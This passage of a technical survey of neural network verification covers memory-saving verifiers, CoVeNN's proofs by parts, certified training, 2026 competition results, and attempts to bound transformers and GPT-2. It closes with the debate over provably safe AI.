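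In deeper networks this loosens the bounds. Some ReLUs lie inside the sharded zones, and the verifier needs limits on their inputs to choose their bounding lines. Computing those limits properly would take another backward pass, with the GPUs exchanging data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic instead, which caused the large errors mentioned earlier. With one sharded zone, the output limits matched the single-GPU limits except for rounding. With two zones they moved by about 2.5 output-score units on one of the networks, and with three by about 750. A robustness proof depends on the difference between two scores, which is usually far smaller than 750, so the bounds with three zones are still sound but probably too loose to prove robustness.

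The second technique splits only the stored weights across the GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before the verifier needs it and delete the assembled copy straight afterwards. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On fully connected networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer, this cut peak memory by 34% to 39%. With 1,024 or fewer, the saving was negligible.

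A simple model shows why the saving is limited. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons, and the verifier keeps C bounding matrices in memory at once. One GPU then stores about (d + C)h² numbers. With P GPUs, each stores about

(d/P + 1 + C)h²

The 1 represents the layer that the GPUs have temporarily assembled. If d and C are both 4, two GPUs reduce the total from 8h² to 7h², and no number of GPUs could bring it below 5h². For the values of C that Vorobyov and Ilyushin considered, two GPUs save only 12% to 21% under this model. They suggest that the single-GPU software also has overhead that the sharded version partly avoids, so some of the measured saving may have little to do with sharding.

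Both figures apply only until the verifier starts splitting into cases. Each case then has its own adjustable ReLU slopes for each output condition, and a GPU processes thousands of cases at a time. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

| Cases per batch | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory per GPU, weights sharded |
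|---|---|---|
| 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Sharding the weights slightly increased memory use, because assembling them takes a little memory. The same happened on a CIFAR-100 network with about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes. A verifier can save memory by processing fewer cases at once, but it loses some of the parallel speed that makes large searches possible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose sharding the slopes next. They tested on only two GPUs, so it is unclear how well either technique would work with more.

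### Verifying a network in parts

CoVeNN, the method that Duong and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces memory use by cutting the network into consecutive parts. It runs an existing verifier on one part at a time. For a network cut in two, it looks for a range of intermediate values that satisfies two conditions:

- Every allowed input to the first part produces values in the range.
- Every value in the range leads the second part to an allowed output.

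Together, the two proofs establish the property for the whole network. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning because the second proof assumes the range that the first guarantees.

The difficulty is finding a range that is wide enough for the first condition and narrow enough for the second. In an example from the paper, two values pass from the first part to the second:

1. The verifier bounds the first part and finds that the values stay within ±5 and ±10. This is certainly true, but the range is too wide to prove the second condition.
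2. CoVeNN searches for extreme values by running the first part on sampled inputs, and finds values up to ±2 and ±4. The true range is probably somewhat wider.
3. It tries a range between the two, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove this, but its bounds do prove ±4 and ±7.
4. With ±4 and ±7 as its assumption, the verifier proves the second condition, and therefore the property.

The third step makes the method efficient because even a failed attempt gives CoVeNN a range it can safely use. CoVeNN repeats this refinement for up to four rounds.

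Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on three autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and four residual image classifiers. They tested each network on 20 robustness properties, with an hour for each property. The table shows how many properties each method proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN |
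|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
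| All 140 properties | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN's gain over NeuralSAT is nearly sevenfold, but its size depends on the choice of networks, and Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools could not solve. On the six-block network, which fits in memory, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT did. The method therefore mainly overcomes the memory limit and does little about loose bounds.

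CoVeNN split the 110-layer network into three parts and proved 13 properties, with or without refinement. Those 13 must have been fairly easy once the network fitted in memory, since the first, coarse ranges were enough. The network is much deeper than VGG-16 but has only 706,000 parameters, so it sets a record for depth but not for parameters.

CoVeNN can fail because it records only a separate range for each intermediate value, which loses the relations between them. If it cut the small example network just before the ReLUs, no refinement could narrow the ranges of the two values there, because both actually range from −2 to 2. The upper limit on y would stay at 4, as with interval arithmetic, so CoVeNN could not prove y ≤ 2.5. Each additional cut adds another place where a proof can fail in this way.

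Time is another limit. On the deep autoencoder, CoVeNN was still running refinement on 15 of the 20 problems when it reached the one-hour limit. Refining more values per round doesn't necessarily help, since each one takes time. CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it refined 64 values per round, 95 with 128, and 91 or 92 with 256.

The method is also incomplete, and returns only "proved" or "unknown". CoVeNN can't report a counterexample when the second part breaks the property at some intermediate value, because there may be no input that produces that value.

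### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training instead changes the network to make it easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class too low a score. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to find a lower limit on m over the whole box around each training image, and uses that limit in the loss.

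For example, suppose the margin is 3 on the original image, an attack reduces it to 1, and intervals guarantee only that it is at least −1. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 1.31, and the true worst-case loss lies between the last two. Adversarial training reduces the 0.31, but the attack may have missed a worse input. Interval-based training reduces the 1.31, which is an upper limit on the loss for every input in the box.

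This also reduces the number of unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.4, and x₁ and x₂ can each range from −0.1 to 0.1. The neuron's input then ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, so the neuron is unstable. If training shrinks the weights to 2 and −1, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.7 and the neuron is stable. At every layer, smaller weights pass on less uncertainty, which lowers the loss. The loss can fall further if a neuron becomes inactive throughout the box, because its output is then always zero and adds no uncertainty to the next layer.

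Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most neurons die during interval-based training. A verifier never has to split a dead neuron, but the neuron also contributes nothing to the classification, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Intervals work surprisingly well, given how loose they are on ordinary networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) showed that networks adapt during training so that the interval bounds become much tighter. Training with tighter relaxations has consistently produced worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) discusses one explanation, which is that tighter relaxations make the loss change more abruptly as the weights change, so it is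 harder to minimise.

Interval bounds make training difficult early on, before the network has adapted to them. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), training on intervals alone often fails to converge. Developers therefore increase the perturbation radius gradually, and some also use linear bounds in the early stages.

Training on pure interval losses tends to restrict the network more than necessary, so the best current methods add an attack. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average:

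loss = w × (interval loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss), with w between 0 and 1

SABR, another leading method, uses an attack to find an input and computes intervals only for a smaller box around it. Neither method's training loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to establish robustness after training. Networks trained with these methods are more accurate than those trained on intervals alone, but they can be harder to verify.

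### What provability costs

The 2026 competition included a benchmark that measures this difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves the network robust. The last column adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, giving the highest certified accuracy a perfect verifier could reach.

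| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
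| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, and the verifier can prove robustness on only about a third.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At ε = 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network had more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one, and its certified accuracy was almost six percentage points lower. The last column shows that the wider network may still be the more robust of the two, but the verifier left too many of its images unresolved to tell. At 8/255, widening the network barely changed the number of timeouts, probably because training for a larger radius favors stable neurons more strongly, although the training settings may have differed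 in other ways.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network: four that α,β-CROWN had solved within 100 seconds, three that it had solved more slowly and three on which it had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, which doesn't split problems into cases, found all 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. Certified training had therefore not removed the need to search through cases on these images, though SuperSimple may also have done worse because it didn't use a GPU.

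Better training methods may not solve the problem soon. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods equally carefully and compared them across the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the newer methods had only a small advantage over the original interval method, which was still the best choice for some of the higher standard accuracies. Their lead was clearer at smaller radii. Researchers also commonly tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images, every method did worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

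They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. Verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The same networks offered the best trade-offs under both limits.

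## Can verification reach transformers and language models?

Verifiers can prove properties of very small transformers and of individual parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 2026 research on language models doesn't yet prove a useful safety property of a complete model, partly because the models are large and partly because it is hard to specify exactly what to prove.

Transformers are the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and patches in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between tokens.

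### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. All three are weighted sums of the token's own numbers. To update a token, attention then works as follows:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After scaling, this gives one score per token: t₁, t₂, …
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is e^(tⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(t₁), e^(t₂) and so on.
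3. The output is the average of all the values, using these weights.

In the layers discussed so far, training has fixed one factor in every multiplication. In attention, both factors depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain quantities. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Neither x − a nor y − c can be negative, so their product can't be negative either, and multiplying it out gives a lower limit on xy. The product of x − a and d − y gives an upper limit in the same way:

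cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

If both x and y lie between 1 and 3, this becomes x + y − 1 ≤ xy ≤ 3x + y − 3. At x = y = 2, the true product is 4 and the limits are 3 and 5.

The largest gap between the limits is (b − a)(d − c), the product of the two ranges' widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the gap, whereas doubling the width of an unstable ReLU's input range doubles its error. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

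Queries and keys also depend on the same input, and a verifier that ignores this loses accuracy. Suppose x = 2 + e and y = 2 − e, with e between −1 and 1. Their product is 4 − e², which lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic gives 1 to 9, and the linear limits above give 3 to 7.

Softmax magnifies the uncertainty. If two tokens' scores can each vary from −1 to 1, the first token's weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. The verifier must also account for the weights adding up to 1. Suppose three weights have the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to equal the first. But because the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4, so the first is always larger.

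Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published an early transformer verifier based on linear bounds in 2020. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, which uses an extended form of zonotope, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) point out in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. A richer kind of set can represent it precisely, but existing versions rely on mixed-integer programs, which are too slow for large models.

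### The vision-transformer benchmark

The competition's main test of transformers uses two classifiers for CIFAR-10 images. Each has 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about a two-thousandth as many as VGG-16. According to Ladner and colleagues, one network has two layers and the other has three. Based on their patch sizes, the two-layer network divides each image into four patches and the three-layer network into 16.

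The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a token's numbers by their own standard deviation, which is another division by an uncertain quantity. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is easy to bound. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

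Each network has 100 local robustness properties to verify at ε = 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the doubts described earlier apply to those that no other tool matched. The designers had removed images that a simple linear-bound method could verify and those with known counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN's 62% does not estimate its success rate on ordinary images.

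Even so, the results show that these tools are far from being able to verify language models. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as either network, and current models are far larger. The GPU memory limit that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease would be an obstacle on its own.

### What researchers have shown about GPT-2

One way around the size problem is to prove a property of one part of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the separate copies of the attention operation within a layer. It examines whether a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every number in the prompt's embeddings can change by up to ε.

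Their method represents sets by polynomials, so it keeps an expression like 4 − e² instead of replacing it with straight lines. It also avoids bounding softmax for this question, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. The verifier only has to prove that one score stays above the others.

The table shows how often each method certified that the most-attended token stays the same. The ceiling is the share of cases in which sampling and attacks found no change. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters.

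| Part of the model | ε | Polynomial sets | Intervals | CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

The new method is close to the ceiling in the first layer but far below it in the second. On GPT-2 medium it also took about 45 minutes per sample.

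Only the first-layer results are proofs in the sense used so far. For later layers, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. A guaranteed allowance exists, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. Attacks found no counterexample to the certified results in 450 tests. This is good evidence that the allowance is usually large enough, but the true error could still exceed it.

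The same caveat applies to the results for the whole model. At ε = 0.002, GPT-2's top-ranked next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs. It stayed ahead of the rest of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, for 20 of the 50.

The first-layer proofs can still reveal differences between heads that ordinary testing misses. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in that layer as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified that one head's most-attended token stayed the same in every sentence, but it could certify this for the other head in only one. Loose bounds can cause certification to fail, but the bounds in this layer are nearly tight, so the two heads probably differ.

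Ladner and Althoff (2026), two of CORA's developers, verified a different kind of property in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers who want to understand a language model often train a simpler stand-in for part of a layer, with features that people can label, such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff treated the original part and the stand-in as two branches of one network and adapted neural network verification to bound how far their outputs can differ.

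The verifier computed bounds for every layer of GPT-2. In the second layer, one type of stand-in typically stayed within 1 of the original in every coordinate, roughly as much as rephrasing a sentence changes the model's own values there. The gap was larger in later layers, and loose bounds aren't the only cause, because attacks also found larger real differences there. Retraining the stand-in for the seventh layer with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%. But the verifier could still confirm only two or three of the 20 most active features as certain to stay in the top 20.

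These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's input set from the values that a sample of rephrased sentences produced at that layer. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the next layer's input set, as in CoVeNN's proofs by parts. Their sets are still too small for this, by a factor of five at the seventh layer.

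### Automata, recurrent models and small tasks

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. The automaton reads a text one token at a time, moving between a finite number of states and multiplying the weights of its moves.

The first step rewrites attention as a running average. If the tokens so far have a total weight of 3 and an average value of 2, a new token with weight 1 and value 6 raises the average to (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3. This method is exact, although the published formula mistakenly divides by the total weight one extra time. However, the weights depend on the final token's query, so the calculation must restart whenever that token changes.

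The second step, an approximation, builds a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a short beginning and a short ending, then compresses the table into an automaton. With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The construction also covers only one simplified attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues add a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match an automaton. Passing it gives confidence that they match over the overall distribution of texts, but doesn't prove that they match on every text.

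Models that replace attention with a recurrent calculation may be easier to bound over long texts. In Mamba, one such design, each step multiplies the old state by numbers that are never negative. Intervals capture this kind of update exactly, without the growth they showed on the rotating square in the section on specialised networks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports tests on document classifiers of this type. Intervals could typically certify a perturbation radius 10 to 18 times larger when the altered token was 1,024 positions back instead of one, because distant tokens matter less. This is encouraging for long inputs, but classifying a document is much simpler than writing one.

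*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) avoids long texts by limiting the task. Its method extracts the part of a small GPT-style model that performs one symbolic task, then uses a solver to check claims about that part over a finite set of inputs. NeuralSAT's developers published ZonoGPT in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. The competition can't yet compare these approaches because none of its 24 regular benchmarks contains a language model.

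### A box of embeddings is not a set of prompts

A verifier that could handle a model of any size would still need a property to prove. Most of the GPT-2 results above concern a small box around the embeddings of one prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution, so the box would contain no real text except the original prompt. A proof about the box rules out harm from tiny numerical changes to the embeddings, but it doesn't cover changes to the words, which are the only changes a user can make.

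Enlarging the box brings in other sentences and many points that correspond to no text, as the competition's sentence-classification benchmark shows. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rephrased each sentence in many ways, converted the results to embeddings of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing them all. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples for 662.

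A counterexample can be any point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding, so the classifiers don't necessarily fail on 61% of rephrased sentences. A proof covers only the box, and a rephrasing that the designers didn't generate may lie outside it.

Ladner and Althoff use a tighter shape for each word, the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of its synonyms. This set still includes points between synonyms that don't correspond to any word, and it doesn't cover sentences with a different structure.

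Checking real texts one by one isn't feasible either, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound method that can only run the model may have to try every allowed input. They conclude that verification needs sets of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that follow a simple pattern.

The allowed outputs are even harder to specify. An image classifier has to give the correct class the highest score, but a chatbot's allowed outputs would have to include every harmless answer and no harmful one, and harmlessness has no agreed formal definition. The same advice about a drug dose could help a nurse and endanger someone else. Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm and prove that the chatbot's answers always score low, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network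 wrongly scores as harmless.

Some requirements are easy to define, such as producing a valid date or never printing a certain password. But ordinary software can check each answer against these requirements before a user sees it, so there is little need to prove that the network meets them.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers nevertheless argue that advanced AI systems should come with proofs of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a framework with three parts:

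- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the drone-stability benchmark, a small example of the framework, the world model is the network that imitates the drone's physics, and the specification is that the Lyapunov function falls at every step. The main argument for the framework is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tries. This matters most for systems whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

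Networks with billions of parameters are a problem for this plan. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that AI systems learn how to do a task and then write ordinary software that does it, together with a proof that the software meets a specification written by people. The software would be deployed instead of the network. Tegmark compares this with asking a scientist who has invented a way to fly a rocket to write the program that flies it, instead of putting the scientist at the controls.

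Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking it is easy, and Tegmark says a checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. Users would therefore not need to trust the AI that wrote the program. Tegmark reports that AI systems could already prove existing programs correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the program and the proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

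These results weaken the objection that proofs are too laborious to write. They provide less evidence about whether people can write the right specification, because the tests supplied one.

It is also unclear how much of a network's ability can become readable code. A route planner can be a short program with a clear specification, but nobody has written a short program that recognises cats as well as a neural network does. If the extracted program multiplied the same millions of weights, proving anything about it would be as hard as verifying the network. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned.

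A more modest approach verifies only the software around a language model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes certificates for the predictable steps around the model and uses the proof language Lean to check them. The certificates list as assumptions anything taken on trust from a model or a person. They can show that the surrounding software handles an answer correctly, but not that the answer is true or harmless.

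Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a broader objection that applies to verified code as well as to networks. Proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body accurate enough to predict the molecule's effects. Someone would also have to measure the real situation well enough to know that the proof applies to it.

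Supporters can reply that the framework guarantees safety only relative to a world model, and that engineers already rely on calculations of this kind. A bridge design assumes a maximum load, and the calculation is useful even though it can't stop someone from driving a heavier lorry across. Stating the assumptions also lets engineers monitor them. For example, a drone could switch to a simpler controller whenever its measured motion departs from the model.

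This reply is convincing for a drone with six state variables and well-understood physics. It is much weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because the world model would have to predict how they act on the advice. Proofs are more realistic for software with a narrow, precise job. Tegmark's group is working on one such case, the messaging app Signal, where a specification can describe who can read a message without predicting what people will do after reading it.
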